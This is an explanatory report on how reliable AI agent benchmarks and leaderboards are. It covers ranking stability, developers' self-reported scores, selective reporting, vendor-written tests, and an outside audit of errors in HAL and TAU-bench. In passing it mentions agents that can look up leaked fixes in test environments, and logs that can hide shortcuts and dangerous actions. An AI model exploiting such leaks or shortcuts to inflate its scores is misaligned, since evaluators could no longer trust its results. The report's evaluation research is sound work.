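Defenders of benchmarks argue that buyers and researchers mostly need to know which system is better, and that a flawed test can still show this. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) makes this case for ImageNet, a test in which models label photographs. A model's error rate on ImageNet is a poor guide to its error rate on other photographs, but models that do better on ImageNet also tend to do better elsewhere.

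A benchmark with faults can still be useful for comparing systems, because a wrong answer key affects all of them and much of the error cancels out when we subtract one score from another. *BigO(Bench)* (2025) tested this by deliberately corrupting 15% of the labels in a coding benchmark. Treating each model's errors as independent overstated the uncertainty in the gap between two models' scores by two to three times.

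The best evidence on agents comes from Terminal-Bench, where Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on both the original and the repaired tasks. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.958, where 1 would mean an identical order. The scores changed more than the rankings did. Buchanan and colleagues report a rise of over 10 percentage points, but the line they fitted to the results implies an average gain of at most about six, so the larger figure probably describes the agents that gained most. In image recognition, *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) compared rankings of 103 models before and after correcting labels, and about 95% of pairs of models stayed in the same order.

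But a ranking of 19 agents can correlate highly with the corrected one and still be wrong near the top. After the repairs, some agents moved by up to three places, and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 rose three. The two weakest agents scored lower. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so fixing them mainly helped the agents that could solve hard tasks. Buyers rarely need a benchmark to tell the best agent from the worst, but a three-place shift could easily change which leading product they choose.

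The defence also fails when a fault affects some systems more than others. A test that requires an unstated function name favours a model that has memorised the original code. A grader that accepts only one solution penalises an agent that finds another. On TAU-bench's airline tasks, the fault meant that an agent that did nothing scored higher than one running on GPT-4o. Zhu and colleagues also cite evidence that better tests would change 24% of the top 50 positions on SWE-bench Verified's leaderboard.

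Similar benchmarks can also rank models differently. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) compared two cybersecurity benchmarks in which models rate the severity of software vulnerabilities. Both ranked the same ten models, but some models' positions differed by up to five places. The benchmarks use different questions and scoring rules, so this is weaker evidence of benchmark faults than a before-and-after comparison. But it shows that a ranking on one benchmark may not hold on another test of the same skill.

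Rankings from flawed benchmarks are therefore good enough to narrow a long list of agents, but not to choose between the top few. An airline also needs to know how often even the best agent will cancel the wrong reservation, which requires accurate scores and not just an accurate ranking.

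## How far can developers' own results be trusted?

Most published scores for AI agents come from the companies that build them. Outsiders who have rerun the tests have usually got similar numbers, so fabrication seems rare. But an accurate score can still mislead a buyer, because the developer chooses how to run the test, which results to publish and which rivals' scores to print beside its own, and sometimes writes the test too.

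### Do the numbers hold up?

The largest check comes from Amazon's cloud-computing division. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 models from seven families, including Claude, GPT and Gemini, on up to four coding benchmarks. The team wrote the scaffold themselves and ran each model five times. Developers had published 66 scores for the same models and benchmarks. The team's results matched 44 of these to within the margin of error and were higher than another 17.

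The team could not reach the other five published scores. Four were on SWE-bench Pro, whose public test environments contain each project's later history, so an agent can look up the fix. Gupta and colleagues estimate that this leak raises the affected models' scores by up to 6.9%, which may explain part of the gap.

Amazon sells access to some of these models, so it has a mild interest in seeing them do well. Still, 61 out of 66 is good evidence that developers' scores are achievable. Customers may not get the same results with their own software, though, because the team adapted its scaffold to each model family. For example, it told Claude models to aim for 50 or 100 tool calls, and hid line numbers from a Grok model because they confused it.

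A developer's score can also be accurate but hard for outsiders to reproduce. OpenAI reported that gpt-oss-20b, a small model that anyone can download, solved 60.7% of SWE-bench Verified, but it didn't disclose the tools or the scaffold. *In harmony with gpt-oss* (Mavrin, 2026) identified the tools by giving the model none and recording which ones it tried to use. Mavrin then built a scaffold around those tools, using the model's own message format, and got 60.4%, with a margin of error of about four points. He restarted attempts that ran out of memory, which may have raised the score slightly.

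Mavrin knew of no earlier outside reproduction, although OpenAI had released the model in August 2025. The larger version, gpt-oss-120b, scored 26% on SWE-bench's public leaderboard, compared with 62.4% in OpenAI's own test. Mavrin found in the leaderboard's logs that the model had tried 860 times to use a file-editing tool that wasn't available. A company that put the model into ordinary software could easily have had the same problem.

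Some attempts to reproduce developers' results fail. The developers of OpenSWE-32B, another downloadable coding model, reported 62.4% on SWE-bench Verified. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) reports only 44.0% for the model on a sample of 100 tasks, even though OpenSWE's developers had supplied settings for the scaffold. The margin of error on 100 tasks is about ten points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the 18-point gap, but the sample may have been harder than the full benchmark.

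A low score from an outside evaluator may also result from the evaluator's own test setup. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that models did significantly better after Epoch upgraded its scaffold, test environments and spending limits in February 2026.

### Choosing what to publish

Developers can leave out a benchmark on which they do badly, or stop reporting one on which a rival leads. OpenAI was slightly behind Anthropic on SWE-bench Verified when it abandoned the benchmark in February 2026. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists 80.9% for Anthropic's Claude Opus models and 80.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5 family, each with its developer's scaffold. The lead was too small to mean much, and OpenAI had good reasons to drop a benchmark whose answers had leaked into training data. But its later announcements no longer included a comparison in which a competitor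 was ahead.

OpenAI explained that decision publicly. A developer that quietly drops a bad result leaves no evidence, so the documented cases are probably the more innocent ones.

The best evidence on what companies leave out comes from *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues. They used language models to find 95 candidate products, of which 30 met their criteria at the end of 2025. Each product had to be publicly available, usable without programming skills, and able to do many kinds of work with little supervision. It also had to be important by at least one measure, such as having a developer worth $1 billion or more. The 30 are made up of 12 chat products, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms for automating office work.

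Seven of the researchers then filled in 45 fields for each product, such as its price, its safeguards and any outside testing. They used only public information and ran no tests. Each researcher handled the same fields for every product, and a second researcher checked the entries. The companies had four weeks to send corrections, but only four companies gave substantive comments.

Nine of the 30 products came with capability benchmark results, and five with results from the company's own safety tests. Only four agents had their own system card, a document that sets out a system's risks and test results: ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. (A case study in the same paper counts only two.) Other developers published documents about the underlying model or nothing. A model's safety results may not apply to an agent built on it, which can also send emails and spend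 money.

Buyers therefore had no capability score for 21 of the 30 products. That share might be lower among agents in general, because Staufer and colleagues excluded products that only write code, and coding has the best-known benchmarks. The platforms for office work are also hard to score, since each customer builds something different with them.

### Choosing the best setup

Terminal-Bench 2 limits the time and memory an agent can use on each task. Most developers in the Amazon study reported scores within those limits, but the published scores for Alibaba's Qwen models came from runs without them. Gupta and colleagues found that removing the limits raises scores by roughly 5–10%. A buyer comparing Qwen's score with a competitor's would therefore be comparing results from different tests, as happened with OpenAI's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3.

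OpenAI's *CUA eval extra information* (2025) is unusually open about smaller adjustments the company made when it tested the model behind Operator, an agent that uses websites through a browser. For OSWorld, a test of desktop software, OpenAI moved the bar of program icons to the right of the screen because this slightly improved the score. For WebArena, which uses copies of websites, it gave the model tips about each site that an ordinary customer's instructions wouldn't include, such as where an online shop's administrators can find customer reviews.

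A developer's scaffold usually gives its model the best score, but sometimes by only a small margin. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* reports that Claude Sonnet 4 solves 72.7% of SWE-bench Verified with Anthropic's scaffold, 72.4% with the best free one and 64.9% with a minimal one. The first two scores are nearly equal, so in this case Anthropic's score is a fair guide to what a careful customer could achieve.

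### Choosing the best run

Developers can also test a system several times and publish the highest score. Suppose an agent has a 56% chance of passing each of 50 tasks, and each attempt is independent. Its score varies between runs with a standard deviation of about seven points. The best of ten runs will on average be about 1.54 standard deviations above its true success rate:

56 + 1.54 × 7 ≈ 67%

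With 500 tasks, the best of ten would average only about 59%, so this trick works much better on small benchmarks.

The best-known dispute over selective reporting concerned chatbots rather than agents. Arena, then called Chatbot Arena, let companies test unreleased models with its voters. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Arena published scores only for released models, so a company could test many versions and release only the one with the highest score.

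To test how much luck could affect a score, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the difference is noise because the margins of error overlap. That is true, but a company that can choose between two noisy scores will choose the higher one.

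The two sides disagree about how much this helps. Singh and colleagues estimate a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 versions in one passage, and about 100 points from testing ten in another. LMArena objected that the size of the gain in the researchers' original simulation depended on an arbitrary assumption about how widely scores vary. LMArena estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said that even this disappears as new votes come in.

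An accompanying technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, also finds a small effect, but it assumes that all the versions are identical, and real versions differ. Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097. LMArena replies that choosing the better version is a genuine improvement and that a good benchmark should help companies do it. This is fair if voters and customers like the same things. Otherwise, a company that picks the favourite among 27 versions may only be learning how to please Arena's voters.

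LMArena promised to label a score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in, if the company had tested more than ten versions at once. The label deals with lucky scores, but companies can still hide the scores of the versions they reject. Willison criticised LMArena's first response for ignoring this problem, which he considered the most interesting part of the paper.

Neither side was neutral. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They said only a few favoured companies knew about private testing. LMArena pointed to a policy it had published in March 2024 and said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models.

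### Comparing with a rival's weaker score

*WebSight* (2025) introduces a web-browsing agent that scored 68% on WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on live websites. The paper's results table lists OpenAI's Operator at 61%, although OpenAI had reported 87%. The lower figure may come from the wrong benchmark, since *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Operator succeeded on 61% of a different, harder set of web tasks. WebSight's own score came from only 50 tasks, so its margin of error is about 13 points. The table lists another agent at 90.4%, so WebSight's developers weren't claiming first place.

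OpenAI made a less obvious comparison of this kind when it launched Operator. A table in OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) compares the model's 38.1% on OSWorld with a previous best of 22.0%, but gives no step limit for either score. The limit matters because OpenAI found that more steps brought higher scores, and it normally allowed its model up to 200 per task. A chart lower on the page offers a much fairer comparison, plotting the scores of OpenAI's model and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet against the number of steps allowed.

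### Operator: 87% or 68.6%?

Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026) later challenged OpenAI's 87% score for Operator on WebVoyager. In *Emergence WebVoyager*, they tested Operator on a revised version of the benchmark, and it succeeded on 68.6% of the tasks.

They had reviewed all 643 original tasks, which cover 15 websites such as Amazon and Google Flights. More than 75 contained fixed dates, many of which had passed. Others were ambiguous. For example, one told the agent to "book" a hotel when it only had to find one. About 15% were so easy that a language model could probably answer them from memory or with one search. Earlier testers had handled these problems differently, and some had removed difficult tasks or made them easier.

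| | OpenAI's test | Emergence's test |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | The original 643, minus 35 broken ones | 535, with many rewritten or replaced |
| Website | Agent could switch to another site | Agent had to use the named site |
| Dates | Not stated | Set a fixed number of days ahead |
| Grader | A language model, GPT-4o | Two people, with written criteria |
| Blocked by a website | Not stated | A person could help, or the tester could retry |
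| Success rate | 87% | 68.6% |

Akkil and colleagues list OpenAI's grading method and the number of tasks it removed as unknown, but OpenAI had published both in its technical notes. It had also warned that WebVoyager results from different times might not be comparable.

Each test had more than 500 tasks, so chance can't explain an 18-point gap. Replacing the easy tasks probably explains some of it. If Operator had passed every easy task and failed every replacement, its score would have fallen from 87% to about 72%. The real effect must have been smaller, because Operator surely passed some of the replacements.

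The change of grader could matter just as much. Akkil and colleagues cite evidence that automatic graders disagree with people on 20–40% of WebVoyager attempts. If GPT-4o's mistakes were mostly failed attempts marked as successes, they could account for most of the gap, but nobody can check this without OpenAI's records of the attempts.

Changes to the websites probably explain less of the gap. They could account for all of it only if about a fifth of the tasks that Operator once passed had become impossible. OpenAI had found only 35 broken tasks (5%) about a year after the benchmark came out, and the Emergence team updated its tasks before testing. But sites can become harder to use without breaking a task, especially if their owners try to keep out automated visitors.

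Akkil and colleagues don't say when they ran the test or which version of Operator they used. OpenAI replaced Operator's model on 23 May 2025, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI updates Operator to o3* (2025). The dates in one sample task suggest that the team prepared that task around the end of April, but they may have run the test after the model changed.

The researchers also had a commercial interest in the result, because they all worked for Emergence AI, which developed a competing web agent, Agent-E, and sells software for managing agents. VentureBeat's *Emergence's AI orchestrator launches to do what big tech offerings can't* reported that this software beat industry standards by 10–30% on WebVoyager. Agent-E had scored 73.2% on the original benchmark, or 81.2% with an added checking step, both below OpenAI's 87%. The paper tests only Operator, so readers can't tell whether Agent-E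 would have done better on the revised tasks.

Xue and colleagues, researchers at Ohio State University and the University of California, Berkeley, had less at stake, and their results support the broader criticism. They built a very simple agent that searched Google and opened one of the results. It solved 51 of 100 WebVoyager tasks, so a high score on this benchmark is weak evidence that an agent can use websites well. They also tested agents on their own benchmark of 300 tasks, with people as graders. Only Operator, at 61%, and one other agent scored higher than a simple agent from early 2024.

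The 87% and the 68.6% are therefore scores on different tests, and the second doesn't show that OpenAI misreported the first. The Emergence team could have measured how much each change mattered by also running the same version of Operator on the old tasks and grading those attempts both ways. For a buyer, the results by website may be more useful than either average. Operator passed every task on Apple's site but only 35% on Booking.com. Booking.com had also been the hardest site for Emergence's own agent, which passed 27.3% of the tasks there in *Agent-E* (2024).

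### When a vendor writes the test

Vendors often write benchmarks because they know the work and can afford to. They also decide what counts as good work, much as a vendor that pays an analyst firm for a study can choose the study's subject. Publishing the code and tasks lets outsiders find mistakes, but it doesn't give them a say in what counts as good work.

Openness helped Sierra's TAU-bench, because outsiders found many of its faults and Sierra accepted many of their corrections. But Sierra still decides which corrections to accept, and it has kept the scoring rule that lets an agent pass some airline tasks by doing nothing.

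Microsoft, which sells tools for building business agents, released a larger benchmark of this type in August 2026. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes 507 tasks for ThinkingBox, a simulated workplace with five kinds of business, including a hotel-booking service and a car insurer. After each attempt, code checks whether the agent made the right changes to the records and no others. In 30 tasks, the agent's final message must also meet requirements such as keeping information confidential.

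The team ran 18 models 20 times on every task, for a total of more than 180,000 attempts. Claude Opus 5 did best, with an average success rate of 66.5%, but it passed only 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times. Qwen3.8-27B passed 89% of the tasks at least once and 11% every time. These results are more useful to a buyer than a single success rate, and others can check them because Microsoft published the code and tasks.

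Microsoft still chose the businesses, wrote their policies and made every simulated customer cooperative. It tested bare models rather than its own products or its competitors'. Li and colleagues compare their benchmark with others on five features, and theirs is the only one with all five. They give TAU-bench only partial credit for detecting unwanted changes, although its grader fails any agent that leaves an extra change in the database. The designers of another benchmark would probably have chosen different features.

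Another drawback of open tasks is that developers can practise on them. Microsoft released software for training models in ThinkingBox, and Li and colleagues report that models they trained this way could compete with leading ones on the benchmark. A buyer would want to know whether a high-scoring model was trained this way, and whether it does as well in a workplace it hasn't seen.

Leena AI's *How Do We Benchmark an Agentic AI System?* describes a much smaller effort. Leena AI sells agents for tasks such as setting up accounts for new employees, and it concedes that vendors' claims, including its own, can almost never be independently reproduced. It published its test scenarios, grading criteria and results for five models. Every tool in the test returns a prepared answer, so all the models get the same information. The test is therefore easy to repeat, but it can't show whether an agent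 would have left a real company's records in the right state.

A language model grades the attempts, so an outsider who reruns the benchmark could reproduce the grader's mistakes. Each workflow has only 7 to 13 scenarios, and Leena AI ran each model once, so one extra failure changes a workflow's score by 8 to 14 points. Leena AI warns that differences of a few points are noise, but much larger differences within a single workflow could also be noise.

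Leena AI invites buyers to adapt the scenarios and test its product alongside competitors'. It hasn't published such a comparison, and a buyer who wanted one would have to get access to each product and pay for the tests.

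## How are errors in agent leaderboards found and corrected?

Testers with no commercial interest in the results also publish wrong numbers. HAL's website listed some agents at twice their real cost and recorded some successful attempts as failures. Liu, a researcher at Shandong University, found these errors in 2026 by recalculating HAL's results from its public files. Liu also examined TAU²-bench and found four errors across the two projects in a few days, without running any agents.

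These errors are separate from faults in the tasks themselves, which affect 24 of the 50 airline tasks by the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's own count. Liu took the tasks and the scoring rule as given, and checked whether the software had applied the rule, calculated the cost of the work and saved the records correctly.

### One call, two prices

HAL calculates an agent's cost from a log of its calls to a model. The logging tool can record the same call twice, once when a general-purpose library receives it and again when the library sends it to the model's developer. Both entries contain the same response and token count. HAL added up the tokens in every entry, so it counted the cost of these calls twice.

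HAL's page *TAU-bench Airline* lists Claude Opus 4.1 with high reasoning effort at $149.98 for the 50 tasks. When Liu counted each call once, the cost came to $74.99.

The duplicate entries appeared only with some combinations of scaffold and developer, so HAL doubled some agents' costs but not others', which can put agents in the wrong order by cost. Of the 134 runs with logs that Liu checked, 70 had exactly double the true number of tokens and 46 had the right number. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, costs were correct for all ten runs with the simplest scaffold but roughly doubled for most runs with the other two, which makes the simplest scaffold's price advantage look bigger than it is.

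The error can also mislead buyers about the cost of extra reasoning. HAL lists a run of Claude Opus 4.1 without extra reasoning, on the same scaffold, at $69.78. That run passed 25 of the 50 tasks and the run with high reasoning effort passed 26, so one more success appears to have cost about $80. If the $69.78 is correct, the extra success actually cost about $5. If HAL doubled that figure too, the extra success cost about $40.

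The reported costs were 36.5% too high in total across the runs that Liu could recalculate. If the $40,000 that HAL's team reported for its rollouts is inflated by the same proportion, the average rollout cost about $1.35 rather than $1.84. An evaluator would then need about $101,000 instead of $138,000 for 75,000 rollouts.

### Attempts that the grader never saw

HAL ran nine models on TAU-bench's airline tasks with two scaffolds. Tool-Calling is specific to TAU-bench, while the Generalist works on several benchmarks. In 41 of the 50 tasks, the correct solution involves reading or changing the database. On those tasks, the Generalist scored 13 percentage points lower than Tool-Calling in HAL's published results. Kapoor and colleagues had concluded from three benchmarks, including TAU-bench, that generalist scaffolds "sacrifice substantial accuracy".

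On the airline tasks, the gap came from how the Generalist ends a conversation. TAU-bench grades an attempt only when the conversation formally ends. Either the agent ends it by calling certain tools, such as the one that transfers the customer to a human, or the simulated customer ends it by replying with a stop marker. The Generalist works through the task, sends the customer one last message and quits. The simulated customer usually doesn't answer that message with the stop marker, so the grader never runs. HAL then scored the attempt zero.

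Liu found that the grader had run on 98% of Tool-Calling's attempts but only 51% of the Generalist's. The effect is easiest to see with 100 imaginary Generalist attempts in the same proportions:

| | Successes | Failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded at the time | 30 | 21 | 51 |
| Never graded, and stored as failures | 13 | 36 | 49 |
| All attempts | 43 | 57 | 100 |

HAL's published score corresponds to the 30 successes in the first row. Grading the other 49 attempts adds 13 successes and raises the Generalist's score to 43%, the same as Tool-Calling's. Excluding the ungraded attempts would also have given the wrong score, 59% (30 of 51).

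To grade the missing attempts, Liu repeated each agent's saved actions on a copy of the airline's database and applied the benchmark's own rule to the result. Liu tested this method on attempts that HAL had already graded, and it matched HAL's verdict on 97% of Tool-Calling's attempts and 84% of the Generalist's. In nearly all the Generalist disagreements, HAL had passed the attempt and Liu's method failed it, so the corrected score of 43% may be slightly too low.

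The correction varies a lot between models. The Tool-Calling scores here come from the same re-grading, which barely changed them:

| Model | Tool-Calling | Generalist, as published | Generalist, fully graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49% | 52% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 37% | 50% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 34% | 43% |
| o4-mini | 41% | 18% | 38% |
| o3 | 49% | 20% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 38% | 17% | 37% |
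| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22% | 20% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 | 29% | 20% | 27% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 31% | 10% | 24% |

The Generalist still trails for seven of the nine models, though usually by a few points. Each of its scores is based on 40 to 82 attempts, so these small gaps could be due to chance. Full grading reversed the order of 48 of the 351 possible pairs among the 27 archived runs with the two scaffolds.

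Most of the Generalist's gain comes from tasks in which the agent should look something up but change nothing, so an agent that does nothing can pass them. Counting these passes makes the comparison fair, since Tool-Calling gets them too, but they are poor evidence that either scaffold can do the tasks.

On tasks that require a change, the Generalist's score rose from 28% to 33%. Liu found 23 new successes on these tasks. These are the clearest errors, because in every one the agent itself had made the required change and HAL had recorded a failure. Liu gives no separate Tool-Calling score for these tasks, so the two scaffolds may not be tied on them.

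The correction also leaves much of the evidence against generalist scaffolds unchanged. Kapoor and colleagues found that the specialised scaffold did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard and 11 of 12 on a set of programming tasks, and Liu didn't re-grade those.

### Actions that the agent never took

TAU-bench adds each action an agent takes to a list. To find out what the final database should look like, the grader resets the data and carries out the correct actions using the same software, which adds them to the same list. HAL then saved the whole list, including the grader's actions, as the agent's actions.

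Suppose an agent talks to Mia Li, the customer who wanted to change her flight, but never cancels her reservation. The grader cancels it to produce the correct database. The saved record then shows a correct cancellation and a score of zero, so a reader might well conclude that the grader made a mistake.

Liu found the grader's actions in 68% of the 2,334 public airline records. In 58 of these, the agent had used no tools, but the record contains the complete correct solution. Liu also replayed the saved actions from a group of records from the start. The outcome matched the recorded score in only 70% of them. This rose to 92% after Liu removed the grader's actions.

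This error doesn't change any agent's score, but it misleads anyone who studies the records. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue that testers should examine logs because a final score can hide shortcuts and dangerous actions. HAL's results support this, but a researcher who relied on these airline records would have credited agents with the grader's work, and a developer who trained a model on them would have trained it partly on the answer key.

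Cutting off the end of each record doesn't solve the problem. The grader's actions usually come last, but they are in the middle if the Generalist transferred the customer to a human. Liu's first analysis searched for them only at the end, and so counted 73 graded attempts as ungraded.

### New grading code for old attempts

The fourth error involves TAU²-bench. To keep old results comparable when the grading code changes, Sierra provides a command that regrades saved attempts with the new code. Liu tried it on three kinds of task.

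The command worked properly for banking tasks. Sierra had announced that its corrections would affect scores, and Liu found no attempt that changed from a pass to a fail. The corrections still moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth and reversed the order of 4 of the 136 pairs among 17 submissions.

Sierra had changed the grading criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks. It listed the changes but didn't warn that they made old and new scores incomparable. When Liu re-graded 800 older attempts, 77 verdicts changed, some in each direction. Models' scores shifted by anything from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 2.5, and GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped places. Someone who compared a re-graded score with an old one could easily have mistaken the effect of the new criteria for a difference between the models.

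The telecom tasks produced a much larger error. In these tasks the customer also has tools, such as phone settings. Some agents work in "solo mode", with no simulated customer, and use the customer's tools themselves. The re-grading command detects solo mode by looking for one agent name. Four files came from a solo agent with a slightly different name, so the command rebuilt the test without the customer's tools.

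Whenever a saved action used one of those tools, the software returned an error because it couldn't find the tool. The command printed a warning and continued without making the action's change. The rebuilt test therefore no longer reflected what the agent had done, and the grader failed many attempts that had originally passed. The four scores fell by 59 to 82 points, one of them from 99% to 17%. A similar file from the agent whose name the command did recognise kept its original score, which is good evidence that the name check caused the drop.

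### Why no alarm went off

None of the programs crashed, because each part did what its programmers intended. Adding up every log entry is a natural way to avoid missing a call. Waiting until a conversation ends before grading it is reasonable, and so is working out the correct database with the same software that the agent used. The telecom command kept running when tools were missing because Sierra wanted old files to stay usable.

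The errors arose from how these parts interacted. Different people had written the parts at different times, and Liu thinks that reviewing any one of them alone would probably have found nothing wrong.

The results looked normal too. HAL used zero to mean both "failed" and "not graded", so nobody could tell from the score which had happened. Both $74.99 and $149.98 are believable prices for 50 tasks. The telecom command printed its warnings but finished with an ordinary-looking percentage.

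A multiple-choice test has fewer interacting parts, so there are fewer places for such errors. Liu expects more of them on other agent leaderboards, which use similar software. This prediction is based on two projects, but both were well maintained, and four errors is a lot to find in a few days.

Liu could find HAL's errors only because the HAL team had published its logs. The team encrypts them to keep the tasks away from web crawlers, but gives readers a way to decrypt them. A leaderboard with private logs could contain the same errors, and outsiders couldn't check. But publishing code and logs isn't enough, because anyone who only reruns the code will reproduce its mistakes.

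### From report to disclosure

The main events took two months, according to Liu:

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 3 September | Liu reported the three HAL errors to its maintainers and posted them alongside the public logs |
| 5 October | The date on the notices that HAL added to its website |
| 7 October | A maintainer replied that the team had reproduced all three errors |
| 2 November | Liu posted a correction to the September report |
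| 3 November | HAL's archived numbers were still unchanged |

According to HAL's notices, the website counted some responses twice when calculating costs, which affected some rows more than others, and the team has not yet recalculated the figures. The notices describe the Generalist's airline scores as lower bounds that readers shouldn't compare directly with Tool-Calling's. They also tell anyone using the logs to remove the grader's actions first, including those in the middle of a record.

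Five weeks is quick, especially for a leaderboard that was already paused. Sierra was slower. By 3 November, it had not replied to either of Liu's reports, one about the flaw in TAU-bench that mixes the grader's actions with the agent's and the other about the re-grading problems in TAU²-bench. A volunteer had written a fix for the solo-mode check, but Sierra had not adopted it.

The evidence for the three HAL errors is stronger because the people responsible for the leaderboard confirmed them. The TAU²-bench findings rest mainly on Liu's work, though Liu's software exactly reproduced one official banking score of 24.74%.

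### HAL's earlier corrections

HAL had corrected its leaderboard before Liu's audit. It originally tested a third airline scaffold, Few-Shot, which came with the official TAU-bench code and shows the model some worked examples before it starts. Kapoor and colleagues had already paid for the runs when they discovered from their logs that these examples included tasks from the test itself. HAL removed the Few-Shot results on 8 December 2025, according to *TAU-bench Airline*.

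Removing the results was better than adjusting them. On the 41 tasks Liu examined, GPT-4.1 scored 51% with Few-Shot and 29% with Tool-Calling, while DeepSeek V3 scored 22% and 38% respectively. The scaffolds differ in other ways too, so nobody can work out how many points the leak added to each model's score.

The other correction raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench Hard. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, submitted a scaffold that used Claude Code, which raised the score from 42% to 77.8%. He also reported several grading errors. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (Kapoor, 2025) explains what went wrong.

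When the team built the benchmark, it ran each task by hand three times and used the results to set a range of acceptable answers. If all three runs gave the same number, the range contained only that number, and the grader rejected correct answers that differed only because of computer rounding. The wording of some other tasks allowed more than one valid answer, but the grader accepted only one.

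The team checked the agent's work by hand and marked it correct on eight affected tasks. They removed a ninth task because the data it needed was no longer online. This took three days and raised the score to 95.5%.

The errors were hard to notice when the benchmark was new because the best agents solved only about 20% of the tasks. Agents that weak rarely got far enough to produce a correct answer that the designers hadn't expected. Kapoor concludes that people need to check the last unsolved tasks by hand, since by then the grader is often at fault rather than the agent.

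HAL's page *CORE-Bench Hard* lists an automatic score of 77.8% and a hand-graded score of 95.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, but no hand-graded score for any other agent. Comparing Opus's hand-graded score with the automatic score of the runner-up, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is 62.2%, would be unfair because Sonnet may have lost marks to the same errors. The two automatic scores are a better basis for comparison, even though both contain mistakes.

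Carlini had a good reason to look into the failures, since he had submitted the scaffold and his employer makes the model. Entrants are likely to find and report errors that lower their scores. They have much less reason to look for errors in their favour, so if a leaderboard relies on their complaints, corrections will tend to raise scores. Finding errors that inflate scores takes a tester who reads the logs, as HAL's team did with Few-Shot, or an outsider with no entry on the leaderboard.

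### Checks that would have exposed the errors

Liu proposes five checks, most of which need only a few lines of code:

1. Publish the share of attempts that the grader actually graded next to each score.
2. Count each model call once when calculating costs, and publish the ratio between the total with duplicates and the total without them.
3. Label every recorded action as the agent's, the simulated customer's or the grader's.
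4. Attach the version of the grader and the tasks to every score, publish a before-and-after table for each re-grading, and stop the process if too many repeated actions give unexpected results.
5. Include a list of known errors in the archives that people download.

The first check, reporting the share of attempts that were graded, is probably the most useful. "30%, with 51% of attempts graded" would have made readers suspicious, and almost any benchmark could report the same figure. Liu cites an audit of 50 repositories of training and evaluation code, none of which reported failed or skipped runs. Sierra already does part of the fourth check. It published before-and-after tables for the banking tasks and now keeps scores from the latest major release separate from older ones.

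The second check is narrower, because a ratio of exactly two is a clear sign of double counting but other mistakes in a cost wouldn't change the ratio. For example, HAL's costs leave out the discounts that developers give when a model reads the same text repeatedly, so even the corrected $74.99 may be more than a customer would pay.

All five checks target errors that Liu had already found. A tester could look for unknown errors by replacing the model with a script that carries out the correct actions and running it through each scaffold. The script should pass every task. A script that ended its conversations as the Generalist does would have failed many of the airline tasks, so HAL could have discovered the problem before paying to run any model.

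### Notes beside unchanged numbers

HAL's notices prevent some mistakes. A reader who sees that the Generalist's scores are lower bounds won't use them to argue that general-purpose agents are bad at customer service. But the notices don't show how much each score should rise. On the 41 tasks, o4-mini's score more than doubles, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rises by eight points.

The notice about costs is harder to use because it doesn't identify the affected rows, so many of HAL's cost comparisons are uncertain. If HAL at most doubled any cost, a reader can be sure that one agent is more expensive than another only when its listed cost is more than twice as high. The airline page lists o4-mini with high reasoning effort at $11.36 and o3 at $14.56, so either could be cheaper.

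A notice also reaches only people who visit the right page. HAL's front page repeats the scores and costs of the top three agents on each benchmark, other researchers have copied numbers into their papers, and some people downloaded the logs before October. Liu points out that *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, an October 2026 survey by members of HAL's group, cites HAL's standardised cost reporting as an example of shared infrastructure. The version Liu read is dated two weeks after the notice that those costs were wrong.

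Replacing the old numbers without a trace would confuse anyone who had already cited them, but HAL could print the corrected numbers beside them, as it did for Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench. This would require no new runs, and Liu has published the scripts for the recalculation. It would mainly take staff time, which is scarce because the project's team has moved on to other research. For now, a buyer should leave the Generalist out of any airline comparison and assume that an agent may cost only half of what HAL lists.

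## How do corrections to analyst reports on agent vendors arise?

Companies buying software for a whole department often consult analyst firms, which publish reports rating technology vendors. Gartner, ISG and HFS Research all publish reports on companies that sell AI agents. Liu could correct HAL's leaderboard from outside because the project had published its logs, but analyst firms keep most of their evidence private. The firm's own staff and the vendors are therefore best placed to spot mistakes. Many vendors also buy services from the firm, so readers may wonder why a report changed after a vendor reviewed it.

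### How a vendor gets its rating

Gartner's best-known report is the Magic Quadrant, a chart that places the vendors in one market by their "ability to execute" and "completeness of vision". Gartner's *FAQ* lists the 15 weighted criteria behind it, none of which is a success rate on a common set of tasks. Four of the criteria concern sales or marketing, and others include financial health, customer experience and geographic strategy.

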